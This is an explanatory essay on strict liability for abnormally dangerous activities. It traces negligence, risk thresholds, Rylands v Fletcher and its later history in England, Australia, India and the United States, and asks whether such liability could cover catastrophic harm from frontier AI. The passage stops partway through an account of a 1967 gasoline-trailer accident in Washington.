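# Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities and the risk of AI catastrophe

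## What strict liability is and how it differs from a limit on risk

Strict liability is a legal rule that makes people pay for harm they cause even if they took all reasonable care to avoid it. Under most accident law, someone who injures another person pays only if they were careless. American courts apply strict liability to a handful of dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives or storing them in populated areas. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) raise the possibility that it could also apply to developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), though they note that courts are hesitant to extend strict liability to new activities.

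Suppose a quarry owner blasts rock a few hundred feet from a neighbour's house. He drills properly, measures his charges, sounds a siren and covers the rock face with heavy mats. Even so, each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a blast injures the neighbour. She gets nothing from the quarry and never agreed to the danger.

### Suing over a blast

If a stone does hit her, the neighbour can sue under tort law. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can seek a remedy in court, usually money. In the United States and England, judges made most of this law case by case, though a legislature can change it by statute. The person who sues is the plaintiff, and the person she sues is the defendant.

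On 27 November 1962, two firms digging a tunnel for the City of New York set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a garage in Brooklyn. The garage's owner, Ann Spano, sued, claiming that the blast had wrecked the building. Robert Davis, who had left his car there for repairs, sued alongside her. Neither tried to prove at trial that the firms had been careless, but they did have to prove causation, meaning that the blasting did the damage. Their evidence was circumstantial. A contractor who rented part of the garage testified that it had no damage before that day, that he heard an explosion at about noon from three blocks away, and that he came back to a cracked wall, a broken window and a cement floor that had popped up. An insurance adjuster said a concussion had damaged the car. The defendants' expert blamed poor maintenance and an ageing building. The trial judge awarded about $4,400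 to Spano and $329 to Davis.

Those sums are damages, the money a court orders the defendant to pay, normally equal to the plaintiff's loss. Courts sometimes add punitive damages to punish and deter. A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or, more often, to stop doing it. An injunction can come before anyone is hurt, whereas damages ordinarily come after. A neighbour who holds an injunction against the quarry can shut it down or set her own price for letting it reopen. If she can get only damages, the owner may carry on blasting without her agreement, and the court decides how much the owner owes her once she can show a loss.

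### What reasonable care leaves over

The ordinary rule in accident cases is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. How much care is reasonable? The best-known answer comes from a case about a barge, decided by Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*

In January 1944, a tug's crew readjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges in New York Harbor, and six of the barges broke loose soon afterwards. One, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole near its bottom. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because its attendant had gone ashore the evening before. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. Its owner, the Conners Company, wanted the other companies to pay for the sinking, and the court had to decide whether leaving the barge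 unattended was careless.

Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability P that the barge breaks away, the size L of the loss if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who skips a precaution is liable if

B < P × L

that is, if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. He put no figures into the formula. He thought it enough that in a crowded wartime harbour, on a short January day, somebody might well do the mooring work badly, and he held that the company should have had a man aboard during working hours of daylight. The company therefore had to absorb a third of the sinking damages itself.

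Figures help at the quarry. Suppose that an injury would cost the neighbour $1 million in medical care, lost earnings and pain. Without the mats, the chance of injury is 1 in 1,000 a year; with them it is 1 in 10,000. The mats thus remove a chance of 9 in 10,000, and 0.0009 × $1 million is $900 a year. If the mats cost $300 a year, an owner who goes without them is negligent. Now suppose that he could halve the remaining risk by using much smaller charges, at a cost of $20,000 a year. That would remove a further chance of 1 in 20,000, worth $50 a year, so he has no duty to do it. (P here is the drop in probability that the precaution buys. Hand had no need to separate this from the whole probability, since on his account a man aboard would have prevented the sinking altogether.)

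Residual risk is the risk that remains after reasonable care. At the quarry, it is the 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 million loss, and under negligence the neighbour bears it. If the loss occurs, she has no claim against anybody.

The formula also sets no upper limit on risk. Suppose a stray blast could do $1 billion of harm instead of $1 million. The smaller charges would then save $50,000 a year in expected harm, and the owner would have to use them. But once every further precaution costs more than it saves, he may keep blasting, however large the remaining risk.

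### Paying without fault

Strict liability moves the cost of the residual risk from the neighbour to the owner. New York made this change for blasting in Spano's case. Since an 1893 decision, *Booth*, its courts had required victims of blasting to prove negligence unless the explosion had thrown something, such as rock, onto their land. Someone whose wall was cracked by the shock alone therefore had to prove fault. Spano and Davis lost their awards on appeal under that rule. New York's highest court then overruled *Booth* in *Spano v. Perini Corp.*, where Chief Judge Fuld (1969) wrote that anyone who blasts must "be liable without fault" for injury to neighbouring property.

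New York judges had softened the old rule by letting a court infer carelessness from extensive damage alone. A blaster could still avoid liability by proving that he had been careful, but Fuld saw no reason to keep that defense, because blasting carries a substantial risk "no matter the degree of care exercised". He also relied on a much older New York case about a canal company whose blasting had knocked down a man's front steps. The judges in that case had argued that if care excused the loss of the steps, it would also excuse the loss of the whole house.

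The *Booth* court had worried that a rule in the neighbour's favour would hold back the growth of towns, because building needs blasting and the rule would take away the blaster's right to improve his land. Fuld answered that the plaintiff in *Booth* had never asked anyone to stop blasting, so the court had to decide only who should pay for the damage, not whether the blasting was lawful. The reply is good but incomplete, since a large enough bill can close a quarry as surely as an order can. But liability leaves the decision to the owner, who can still judge that the stone is worth paying for the harm.

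But Fuld sent the case back instead of awarding Spano damages, so that a lower court could weigh the evidence on what had cracked the garage. Under strict liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness but still has to prove causation.

The rule also does not cover everything that might hurt a neighbour. In American law, the activity usually has to count as "abnormally dangerous". The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of judge-made rules by the American Law Institute that binds only where courts adopt it, limits the category to uncommon activities with a foreseeable and "highly significant" risk that remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, a teaching page that prints the text, also describes a farmer who burns off straw with all the proper barriers in place and whose fires still escape about 10 percent of the time.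 The quarry's risk is a thousand times lower, but the definition contains no figure that would settle whether the quarry falls outside the category. A judge has to weigh how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Once an activity is in the category, the neighbour need not prove that the risk was high, and the owner cannot defend himself by showing that it was low.

### Four answers to the same risk

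A legal system has at least four ways to deal with the quarry.

| Response | What the owner must do beforehand | What happens if the neighbour is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents | He pays only if he skipped one |
| Strict liability | Nothing beyond ordinary care; nobody has to approve the risk | He pays, careful or not |
| Prohibition | Stop blasting | With no blasting, there is no injury |
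| Numeric threshold | Keep the risk below a stated figure | That depends on which liability rule applies alongside |

The last of these comes from safety regulators rather than from tort. A risk threshold is a stated probability of harm below which an authority treats a risk as acceptable. One of the clearest examples is *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published in 2001. It divides risks into three regions. The bottom region contains risks that HSE regards as broadly acceptable, with a guideline upper limit of a 1 in a million chance of death a year for any individual. The top region contains risks that HSE regards as unacceptable whatever the benefits. It begins at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers, and at 1 in 10,000 for people outside the workplace who bear a risk for society's benefit.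 People may have to tolerate risks in the middle region, provided that the operator keeps them as low as reasonably practicable.

If the injury in the quarry example would be fatal, the neighbour's risk is exactly at HSE's upper limit. Suppose the owner doubles his blasting, which doubles the chance of the injury. Under HSE's framework the risk is now unacceptable, and barring exceptional reasons the owner must reduce it or stop. Under strict liability, his expected bill rises from $100 to $200 a year, and he carries on if the extra stone is worth more than the increase.

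HSE explains the gap by distinguishing kinds of criteria. One kind starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, and it usually leads to a fixed limit. Another, which includes Hand's formula, compares the cost of a safety measure with its benefit and, as HSE points out, puts no upper bound on the risk. HSE uses the rights-based limit at the top of its scale and mostly cost-benefit reasoning lower down.

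The numerical limits matter less in practice than they seem to. HSE calls them guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks and concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". One reason is that most British industries do far better. For example, the average annual risk of death to the public from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million in the late 1990s. Another is that public alarm often makes a risk unacceptable before it reaches the limits. HSE has a separate test for disasters, under which an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year. In 2025, while republishing the framework as webpages, HSE said that it did not intend to change the principles.

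American rocket launches are subject to a legally binding limit on risk. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Safety criteria* allows a launch only if the expected number of casualties among the general public is no more than 1 in 10,000, and no member of the public faces more than a one in a million chance of becoming a casualty. The expected number is the number of people an accident would hurt multiplied by its probability, so a one in a million chance of hurting a hundred people reaches the limit, as does a 1 in 10,000 chance of hurting one person. The operator must analyze these risks before launch, using statistically valid methods. An operator that launches above the limit breaks the rule even if nobody is hurt. Under strict liability, by contrast, a quarry owner who blasts for thirty years and hurts nobody owes nothing, however high the risk was.

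That makes a threshold the more protective rule when the estimate behind it is sound. Often it is not, and HSE warns that numerical estimates used alone can mislead and lead to inadequate safety. Strict liability has an advantage here because nobody has to agree on the odds in advance. An owner who underestimates the danger of his blasting still has to pay for the injuries it causes. In the New York Supreme Court's 1966 decision in *Heimer v. Johnson, Drake & Piper*, a judge quoted an older ruling that stored dynamite was so dangerous that it "ought to be at the owner's risk".

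Strict liability relies on the owner being able to pay for the harm. If one neighbour suffers a $1 million injury, the owner usually has assets or insurance, and she or her family can collect. This fails for the worst accidents that people now fear from frontier AI. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, the prospect of damages cannot give a company a financial reason to avoid harms that would cost more than it has, and after a large enough disaster there might be no claimants or working court either. Strict liability sets no maximum probability of harm and does not require anyone's consent before the risk begins. Everything it does for the neighbour depends on payment afterwards, so it is unclear whether it can serve for a catastrophe after which nobody could be paid.

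## Rylands v Fletcher and its later history in England, Australia and India

English judges imposed a similar form of strict liability a century before Fuld imposed it on blasters in 1969. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), they made two mill owners pay for flooding a neighbour's coal mine, though neither had been careless. They stated the rule so broadly that it could have covered most dangerous industry, and American judges, after some early resistance, drew on it in their own law. English judges spent the next century and a half narrowing it. Australia's highest court absorbed it into negligence in 1994, and India's had already replaced it with a much harsher rule.

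### The reservoir and the mine

John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks owned a mill in Lancashire and wanted a reservoir to supply it with water. They got permission to build one on nearby land and hired an engineer and a contractor, who did all the work. In *Transco plc v. Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003), a later House of Lords case about the same rule, Lord Bingham noted that the historian Brian Simpson had visited the reservoir and found it still in use, covering an acre and a half and holding over 4 million gallons when full.

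Forgotten coal workings lay beneath the site: five vertical shafts, plugged with soil and rubbish, and some horizontal passages. Thomas Fletcher mined coal under land close by, and his digging had broken through into those passages. The contractors found the shafts while excavating the reservoir bed, but they finished the job. *A Thing Less Likely to Do Mischief*, Chan-Wei's Oxford student article on the rule, recounts that they did not tell the mill owners. When the reservoir was full or partly full, the weight of the water broke through the plugs, and the water ran along the passages into Fletcher's mine.

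Rylands and Horrocks, the mill owners Fletcher sued, had chosen the site without negligence and knew nothing of the shafts. Their engineer and contractor had seen the shafts but did not take the care they could have. An employer is not ordinarily liable for the negligence of an independent contractor, someone hired to produce a result and left to decide how. Fletcher first claimed in negligence, and the Court of Exchequer rejected the claim in 1865 by two judges to one. He then argued that the mill owners were liable even if they had not been negligent.

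Fletcher won on appeal in the Exchequer Chamber. Mr Justice Blackburn (1866) laid down a general principle about dangerous things, rather than just holding the mill owners responsible for their contractors. Anyone who brings onto his land, for his own purposes, something likely to do mischief if it escapes keeps it there "at his peril", and must pay for the damage that naturally follows if it gets out. Blackburn compared the reservoir to straying cattle, filth from a neighbour's privy and fumes from an alkali works. In each case the victim has done nothing wrong, and the harm would not have happened if the neighbour had not brought the thing there. He allowed a few excuses, such as the victim's own fault and, perhaps, an act of God.

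The mill owners appealed to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, and lost again. In his 1868 speech, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)*, Lord Cairns agreed with Blackburn and called the principles "extremely simple". But he attributed the mill owners' liability to a "non-natural use" of their land, a phrase that caused more trouble than anything else in the case.

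Each condition excludes some claims. Because the defendant must have brought the thing onto his land, he is not liable for what was there naturally. Lord Cairns illustrated this with two earlier disputes between mine owners. In the first, a man dug out all his coal and let water run downhill into the mine below. He was not liable, because the lower owner could have left a barrier of coal. In the second, a man pumped water up to a higher level, from which it flowed into his neighbour's mine, and he was liable. The thing must also be likely to do mischief, which distinguishes a reservoir from a pile of sand, though almost anything can do damage in the wrong place. It must escape, so the rule protects neighbours but not people on the defendant's own land. Finally, the use must be non-natural. Lord Cairns seems to have meant little more than "artificial" by this, but later judges read it as "unusual",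 which excludes far more claims.

In March 1864, while Fletcher's case was on its way through the courts, the Bradfield reservoir near Sheffield burst and killed about 250 people. Simpson argued that public anxiety about dams lay behind the decision. In *Transco*, Lord Hoffmann accepted this and called *Rylands* an isolated victory for the view that a business should bear the cost of the accidents it causes.

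### Exceptions, explosives and solvents

Within a year of the decision, Blackburn himself advised the House of Lords that a company running works authorised by Parliament is not liable for damage it causes without negligence, unless the statute provides otherwise. This exception took most railways, waterworks and gas mains outside the rule. It also covered the Bradfield reservoir, built under statutory powers, so the householders it flooded in 1864 would have had to prove negligence.

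In 1876 judges excused a landowner whose ornamental lakes had overflowed in an exceptional rainstorm. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913) they excused the occupier of a building where a vandal had blocked a washbasin and left the tap running, ruining goods on the floor below. Lord Moulton added that the rule applied only to a "special use" of land that brought increased danger to others, and not to ordinary uses or ones that benefit the community. Lord Hoffmann thought these excuses hard to reconcile with any serious principle for allocating risk. If the rule is meant to make whoever stores water pay for the damage when it escapes, it is odd to excuse him because of heavy rain.

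The best chance to turn the rule into a general principle came from an accident at a wartime munitions factory. In August 1942 a high explosive shell blew up at a factory operated by J. Lyons and Company, killing one man and injuring several other people, including Read, an inspector whom the Ministry of Supply had directed to work there. She did not allege negligence. According to the report of the House of Lords' *Read v. J. Lyons & Co., Ltd* (1946), she argued that makers of such shells are strictly liable to people on the premises as well as to those outside. The trial judge agreed. *Torts-Strict Liability* (1947), an American law review note, reports that he held making munitions to be both a non-natural use of land and an ultra-hazardous activity. The Court of Appeal reversed him, and the House of Lords dismissed Read's appeal in October 1946, though lawyers usually date the case to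 1947, when the main law report came out.

Read lost because nothing had escaped. Viscount Simon defined an escape as movement from a place that the defendant occupies or controls to a place that he does not, and both Read and the shell were inside the factory. This test does not depend on how dangerous shells are. If the blast had wrecked a house across the road, its owner could at least have argued for compensation under the rule, but the rule would not have covered damage to a car in the factory's car park, as Lord Scott later pointed out in *Transco*.

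The Lords refused a request from Read's lawyers to drop the requirement of escape from the defendant's land and ask only whether the activity was unusually risky. Lord Macmillan reasoned that a legal list of dangerous activities would not work, because things once thought highly dangerous come to seem reasonably safe as the world progresses. He also doubted that the rule covered personal injury.

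The House of Lords narrowed the rule again in *Cambridge Water Company v. Eastern Counties Leather plc* (1993). For years until 1976, workers at Eastern Counties Leather's tannery in Sawston, near Cambridge, spilled small amounts of a solvent used to degrease pelts. The solvent seeped into the ground, and groundwater carried it to a borehole about 1.3 miles away, which a water company had bought to supply the public. The company sued when it found the water contaminated. The trial judge held that the tannery had not been negligent, because nobody there could have foreseen at the time of the spills that they would harm a distant water supply. The water company pursued its claim under *Rylands*, and the case reached the House of Lords.

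Lord Goff found for the tannery, ruling that a defendant is liable only for damage of a kind that he could reasonably have foreseen. Liability still does not depend on negligence, because the defendant need only have been able to foresee the harm an escape would do, not the escape itself. A mill owner whose reservoir bursts without warning is still liable, because he could have foreseen that 4 million gallons of escaping water would cause a flood. The tannery was not liable because, in the early 1970s, it could not reasonably have foreseen that a spill on a factory floor would threaten drinking water miles away. Lord Goff based the requirement on the history of *Rylands*, which he took to be an extension of nuisance, the tort that protects occupiers of land from interference by their neighbours. Nuisance already limited damages to foreseeable harm.

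Part of the ruling favoured claimants. Lord Goff called the storage of large quantities of chemicals on industrial premises an "almost classic case" of non-natural use, and he hoped that with foreseeability as a limit, judges would stop stretching the idea of ordinary use to exempt industry. Lee's (1994) commentary, *Cambridge Water v. Eastern Counties Leather*, is subtitled "The Polluter's Charter", but Lee concluded that liability is strict where the damage is foreseeable. The limit left the water company to pay for damage the tannery had not foreseen. This limit matters most for new technologies, because their operators often do not yet know what kinds of harm the technologies can do.

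### Abolition in Australia, survival in England

Three months later, in March 1994, the High Court of Australia decided *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones*. General Jones kept frozen vegetables in the port authority's cold store at Burnie, in Tasmania. Contractors extending the building welded close to stacked cartons of highly flammable insulation. Sparks set the cartons alight, and the fire destroyed the vegetables. As in Fletcher's case, a landowner had hired contractors who were careless.

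A majority of the judges held the port authority liable but declared that negligence had absorbed the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*. They could find no principle in a century of cases for deciding which substances were dangerous or which uses were non-natural, and thought that decisions had become ad hoc and subjective. Negligence had also grown so much since the 1860s that most people who could win under *Rylands* would win without it. The majority instead relied on a non-delegable duty. Someone who brings a dangerous substance onto his premises, or lets others do dangerous work there, must ensure that everyone involved takes reasonable care. He cannot discharge that duty by hiring a reputable firm. The care required increases with the danger, until it comes close to a guarantee of safety.

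On that approach Fletcher would probably have won, since his neighbours' contractors had been careless. People hurt when nobody was careless would lose. If the quarry were in Australia, a neighbour hurt despite the mats and the measured charges would have to show what else the owner should have done. The change is small if such accidents are rare, but large if they are the main concern. Lord Walker also pointed out in *Transco* that even a claimant with a good negligence case has to prove it, perhaps against a powerful company, whereas under *Rylands* the defendant has to prove an excuse.

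In 2003 the House of Lords was asked to follow Australia in a case about a burst water pipe. Stockport council owned an 11-storey block of 66 flats, supplied with water by a three-inch pipe. The pipe cracked in 1992 and leaked for a long time without anyone noticing. An old landfill site under the block absorbed the water until it was saturated. Water then ran down to a disused railway embankment, and a section of the embankment collapsed, leaving 27 metres of high-pressure gas main unsupported. Transco, which owned the main, spent £93,681 on repairs and sued the council under *Rylands*, without alleging that carelessness had caused the leak.

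The House of Lords ruled against Transco and restated the rule. According to Lord Bingham, a claimant must show that the defendant kept something exceptionally dangerous on his land and that doing so was extraordinary and unusual for that place and time. A water pipe supplying a block of flats meets neither condition.

His test for danger requires that the defendant recognised, or ought to have recognised, an exceptionally high risk of harm if the thing escaped, "however unlikely an escape may have been thought to be". A dam above a town therefore does not fall outside the rule just because a burst is unlikely, since the test concerns how much harm the water would do if it escaped. Lord Hoffmann's speech differs slightly, because he considered whether the pipe was more likely to break than ordinary plumbing and found no evidence that it was.

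Lord Hoffmann also proposed asking whether the victim could reasonably have been expected to insure against the damage, and he thought any sensible owner of a gas main would insure against subsidence. Lord Hobhouse objected that insurance costs money and that whoever creates a risk should pay the premium. He wrote that nobody would excuse careless drivers on the ground that some people can afford comprehensive car insurance.

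Lord Bingham and Lord Hoffmann also settled the doubt Lord Macmillan raised in 1946. Because *Rylands* is a branch of nuisance, which protects interests in land, nobody can use it to claim for death or personal injury. If the quarry's owner blasted in England, his neighbour might recover for a cracked wall without proving fault, but she would have to prove he was careless to recover for her own injuries.

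The result fits poorly with one of Lord Bingham's reasons for keeping the rule. He thought it was just to impose liability without fault in a small class of cases, and mentioned the memory of Aberfan, the Welsh village where a colliery waste tip slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people. On his own reading of the rule, claimants could have recovered for the damaged buildings but not for the deaths. His other reasons were more cautious: Parliament had passed laws on water and reservoirs that seemed to assume the rule existed, the Lords had reaffirmed it only ten years earlier, and France and Germany gave neighbouring landowners comparable protection.

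The Lords kept the rule in *Transco*, but counsel in that case could not find a reported case since the Second World War in which anyone had won under it. Fordham (2004), in *Surviving Against the Odds*, argues that the rule failed to fulfil its early promise because the law of negligence grew and judges were uneasy about strict liability except in extreme circumstances.

### Why the judges deferred to Parliament

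The English judges objected to courts introducing strict liability for dangerous industry, not to the liability itself. Lord Goff gave the fullest explanation in *Cambridge Water*. He reasoned that Parliament could name the activities covered, so that the people carrying them on would know the liability applied to them, and could set precise criteria for who pays and how much. In 1970 the Law Commission, the official body that advises on law reform, had considered a general category of especially dangerous activities and expressed serious misgivings about how anyone would apply it. Lord Goff saw no reason for judges to adopt an approach the Commission had been unwilling to take. He thought the argument for leaving the matter to Parliament was especially strong for pollution, where, as Estates Gazette reported, national and international bodies were already working on legislation.

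*Transco* illustrates what a statute can do that a judge cannot. Under the Water Industry Act 1991, a water company must pay for damage from a leaking main "however caused", even if vandals or a storm caused the leak. The Act excludes some claimants, including gas suppliers, who have to insure themselves. Transco would therefore have had no claim under the Act if the leak had come from the water company's high-pressure main instead of the council's pipe. The exclusion settles in advance which insurer pays, which avoids a lawsuit.

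Chan-Wei cites the legal scholar Peter Cane, who argued that the level of risk people will accept from an activity depends on how much they value it. A judge who declares an activity ultra-hazardous is therefore partly judging its worth, which looks more like politics than law. Lord Walker similarly warned courts not to weigh the general good against the risk to individuals.

Critics on the other side think the judges gave up too soon. John Fleming, who wrote a leading torts textbook, complained that *Read v Lyons* had cut short the development of a general theory of liability for ultra-hazardous activities. Chan-Wei argues that any statutory list of activities will leave gaps. He also doubts that ultra-hazardous activities are as hard to define as the judges claimed, since American lawyers have written definitions and courts everywhere apply loose standards such as the reasonable person.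 Rather than blanket strict liability, he proposes a separate test for them that would require only a smaller degree of fault.

An Estates Gazette article on *Cambridge Water* suggested that growing awareness of environmental damage supported basing liability for such damage on risk rather than fault. Others thought even Blackburn had gone too far. Fridman's *The Rise and Fall of Rylands v. Fletcher* (1956) argued that Blackburn had returned to medieval ideas just as the courts were making tort law a more flexible way to balance conflicting interests.

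Deference to Parliament works well for hazards that Parliament has already noticed. For water mains, nuclear sites and waste, it has written detailed rules, some of them stricter than *Rylands*. But legislators do not act on a new hazard until someone has been hurt, or at least frightened, and until then victims must prove negligence. Lord Hobhouse thought the common law rule still had a use because regulation may give the people at risk no say, and a government may put some national need ahead of them.

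### India after Bhopal

India's Supreme Court changed the law without waiting for Parliament. On the night of 2 December 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal owned by the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and killed thousands of people. On 4 December 1985, a tank collapsed at a chemical plant in Delhi and released a cloud of oleum, a concentrated form of sulphuric acid. M.C. Mehta, a lawyer, had already petitioned the Supreme Court to have the plant moved away from residents, and lawyers' groups now asked the court to order compensation as well.

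In *M.C. Mehta v Union of India*, decided in December 1986 and reported in 1987, Chief Justice Bhagwati wrote that *Rylands* belonged to an age before modern science and industry and that Indian judges did not need to follow it. He held that an enterprise engaged in a hazardous or inherently dangerous activity owes the community an absolute duty to ensure that nobody is harmed. If anyone is, the enterprise must pay compensation, and none of the *Rylands* exceptions applies. It cannot plead a storm, sabotage or the care it took as a defence. Claimants need not be neighbours or own land, and they can recover for personal injury. The rule also covers workers inside the plant, so the claimant in *Read v Lyons* would have succeeded under it.

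Bhagwati's justification is close to the one Lord Hoffmann found underlying *Rylands*. When a society lets a company run a hazardous process for profit, it can presume that the permission is conditional on the company absorbing the cost of accidents as an overhead. The company is also the only party with the means to discover the dangers and guard against them, and a person living near the plant may be unable to work out which part of the process hurt him.

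Ordinarily, a small workshop and a giant corporation that cause the same injury owe the same damages. *Mehta* introduced a rule that the larger and more prosperous the enterprise, the more it must pay, so that the award would deter. The obvious objection is that a victim receives more for the same injury if they live near a rich company. The rule also does not address disasters that cost more than the company has.

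The judges announced the rule but did not apply it. They left open whether a private company could be liable under the constitutional procedure Mehta had chosen, and told the Delhi legal aid board to bring the victims' claims in the ordinary courts. This made the rule's status doubtful. Union Carbide settled the Bhopal litigation for $470 million in 1989. When the Supreme Court reviewed the settlement two years later, Chief Justice Misra remarked that the statement of the rule in *Mehta* had not been necessary to the decision, which would mean that it did not bind later courts.

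Another bench disagreed in 1996. Chemical companies at Bichhri, a village in Rajasthan, had dumped toxic sludge that ruined the soil and the wells. The court held that *Mehta* was binding law and that the companies must pay to clean up the damage. They kept contesting the bill, and in 2011 the Supreme Court was still ordering one of them to pay its roughly 370 million rupees, plus compound interest.

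## Which activities count as abnormally dangerous in American law

For most of the twentieth century, historians believed that American judges had largely rejected the English precedent, *Rylands v. Fletcher*. In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), a steam boiler had exploded because of a manufacturer's defect, though its owner had not been careless. New York's highest court held unanimously that anyone claiming for the damage had to prove negligence. The judges argued that people in a civilised society give up some of their rights so that industry can grow, which serves the general good. Six months later, Judge Charles Doe of New Hampshire called strict liability a relic of primitive times, and New Jersey's judges also rejected the precedent in 1876. Pennsylvania's judges accepted *Rylands* in a suit against a coal company, then reversed themselves in the same suit in 1886, partly out of concern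 for the state's coal industry.

Shugerman (2000), in *The Floodgates of Strict Liability*, showed that historians had generalised from these few northeastern states. By his count, between the mid-1880s and the early 1910s, courts in fifteen states and the District of Columbia solidly accepted *Rylands*. Nine more states leaned towards it, five wavered, and only New Hampshire, Washington and Kentucky consistently rejected it. He counted a state as accepting the rule if its courts had cited it with approval and no later case in the period cast doubt on it. This is a fairly weak test, since a judge can praise a rule in passing while deciding the case on other grounds. Even so, the count largely contradicts the older view that American courts mostly rejected *Rylands*.

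Shugerman traces the change mainly to burst dams. In 1889 a badly built dam above Johnstown, Pennsylvania, gave way and the flood killed about 2,000 people. The lake behind it belonged to a club whose members included Andrew Carnegie. Two months later the *American Law Review* urged courts to adopt *Rylands*, and many did in the 1890s, including Pennsylvania's. The flood cannot explain why about half a dozen western and midwestern states had already moved towards the rule. In California, one of these states, Shugerman points to earlier floods and a long fight over destructive gold mining.

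### Three versions of the test

Most states already recognised some version of the rule by 1938, when the American Law Institute first wrote it down. The Institute dropped the English rule's wording about things that escape from land, so it no longer mattered whether the harm had crossed a boundary. It imposed liability on anyone who carried on an "ultrahazardous" activity, meaning one that is not a matter of common usage and necessarily involves a risk of serious harm that the utmost care cannot eliminate.

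In 1977 the Institute renamed the category "abnormally dangerous" and replaced the definition with six factors for a judge to weigh. The judge considers whether the activity carries a high risk of some harm, whether the harm is likely to be great, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, how far the activity is from common usage, whether it is out of place where it happens, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community. According to the official comments, one factor may not be enough, and a plaintiff ordinarily needs several.

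The 2010 version went back to two conditions, a highly significant risk that reasonable care leaves over and a lack of common usage.

| | 1938 | 1977 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | A risk of serious harm | A high degree of risk; harm likely to be great | A foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm |
| Care | Utmost care cannot eliminate the risk | Reasonable care cannot eliminate it | It remains when all actors take reasonable care |
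| Common usage | Rules out strict liability | One factor among six | Rules out strict liability |
| Unsuitable place | Not a separate condition | One factor among six | Not a separate condition |
| Value to the community | Not a separate condition | One factor among six | Deliberately left out |

Simons welcomed the shorter 2010 test in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* and called the six-factor 1977 test "spongy and indeterminate". In a teaching example from Lewis & Clark Law School, a company makes computer components essential to the modern economy at a plant in a residential neighbourhood. It stores a toxic by-product with all reasonable care but often has to open the bins, and the wind will probably carry fumes next door eventually. Under the 1977 factors, the company could cite the value of its components in its defence. A judge applying the 2010 conditions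 would disregard that value but still consider the neighbourhood, because fumes do more harm near houses than in a desert.

### Where probability comes in

None of the 1938, 1977 and 2010 texts gives a figure for how great the risk must be. The 1977 text lists probability and severity as separate factors, but under its official comments an activity can qualify even when the chance of harm is comparatively slight, if the possible harm is great enough, as with a nuclear explosion. A recognisable risk of minor harm is not enough.

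Judges do not turn this into a calculation like the one Hand proposed for negligence. In a case about spilled gasoline, described below, the court called the danger "almost beyond calculation" and imposed strict liability without estimating how often such spills happen.

Once an activity counts as abnormally dangerous, the defendant is liable however careful he was and however unlikely the harm was, but only for the kind of harm that made the activity abnormally dangerous. The drafters illustrated the same limit for wild animals with a tame bear. If the bear mauls someone, the keeper is liable however careful he was. If it escapes and falls asleep on a dark road, and a careful motorist runs into it, the keeper is liable only if he was negligent in letting it out. By the same reasoning, strict liability does not apply when a gasoline truck knocks down a pedestrian without spilling anything.

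The 1977 Restatement of Torts kept the traditional rule that a victim's carelessness ordinarily does not affect her recovery. Under the 2010 version, a court reduces her damages according to her share of responsibility.

### Blasting

Blasting meets all three versions of the test more easily than any other activity, because it can crack walls even when done carefully and few people do it. In most states, judges don't apply the test to blasting, because a blanket rule makes blasters liable once the plaintiff proves causation.

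Maine was late to change. In 1950 its highest court rejected *Rylands* in a blasting case because it believed that most states had switched to negligence and that a deserving victim could usually prove negligence. If Shugerman's count is right, the court was probably wrong about the other states. It reconsidered in *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting* (2009), a leading opinion that Open Casebook reprints.

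Between October 2004 and August 2005, a contractor replacing a bridge near the Dyers' house in Prospect set off more than 100 blasts, the closest about 100 feet from the house. A survey by the contractor and a family video had recorded the house's condition beforehand. By spring, the middle of the basement floor had dropped by up to three inches and new cracks had opened. Six blasts slightly exceeded the federal Bureau of Mines' guideline for vibration, but the Dyers' expert also testified that blasts within the guideline could damage a house on loose, unknown fill.

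The majority overruled the 1950 decision. They counted at least 41 states with some form of strict liability for blasting, two of which clearly limited it to damage from flying debris. They reasoned that whoever gains from a useful but dangerous activity should bear its costs, and they thought the change would cost little because the state already required blasters to carry liability insurance. The insurance argument is weak, since insurers that pay more claims will charge higher premiums.

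The Dyers still had to prove causation. Because the majority adopted the 1977 factors instead of a blanket rule, the trial judge also had to decide whether this blasting, in this place, was abnormally dangerous. The majority liked that those factors include an activity's social value, which the Institute's drafters had by then removed from the proposed new version. A case-by-case test also makes the probability of harm relevant again, because the blaster can argue that the risk is low while the judge is deciding how to classify his work.

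Two of the seven judges dissented on strict liability. Justice Alexander pointed out that the Dyers already had enough evidence to take a negligence claim to trial. Chief Justice Saufley objected that builders and insurers had relied on the old rule for fifty years and that nobody had shown the court how the new one would affect Maine's economy.

### Gasoline on the road and under the ground

On the evening of 22 November 1967, 17-year-old Carol House was driving home from her after-school job in Olympia, Washington, when she drove into a pool of gasoline and died in the fire. A trailer carrying 4,800 gallons had broken away from a truck on the freeway above, crashed through a fence and landed upside down on her road. Her family sued the driver and the trucking company. The defendants showed that the driver had inspected the trailer that evening and that the company had serviced it regularly.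 They also produced evidence that the trailer's springs had broken under a stress that no inspection could have predicted. The jury found for the defendants.

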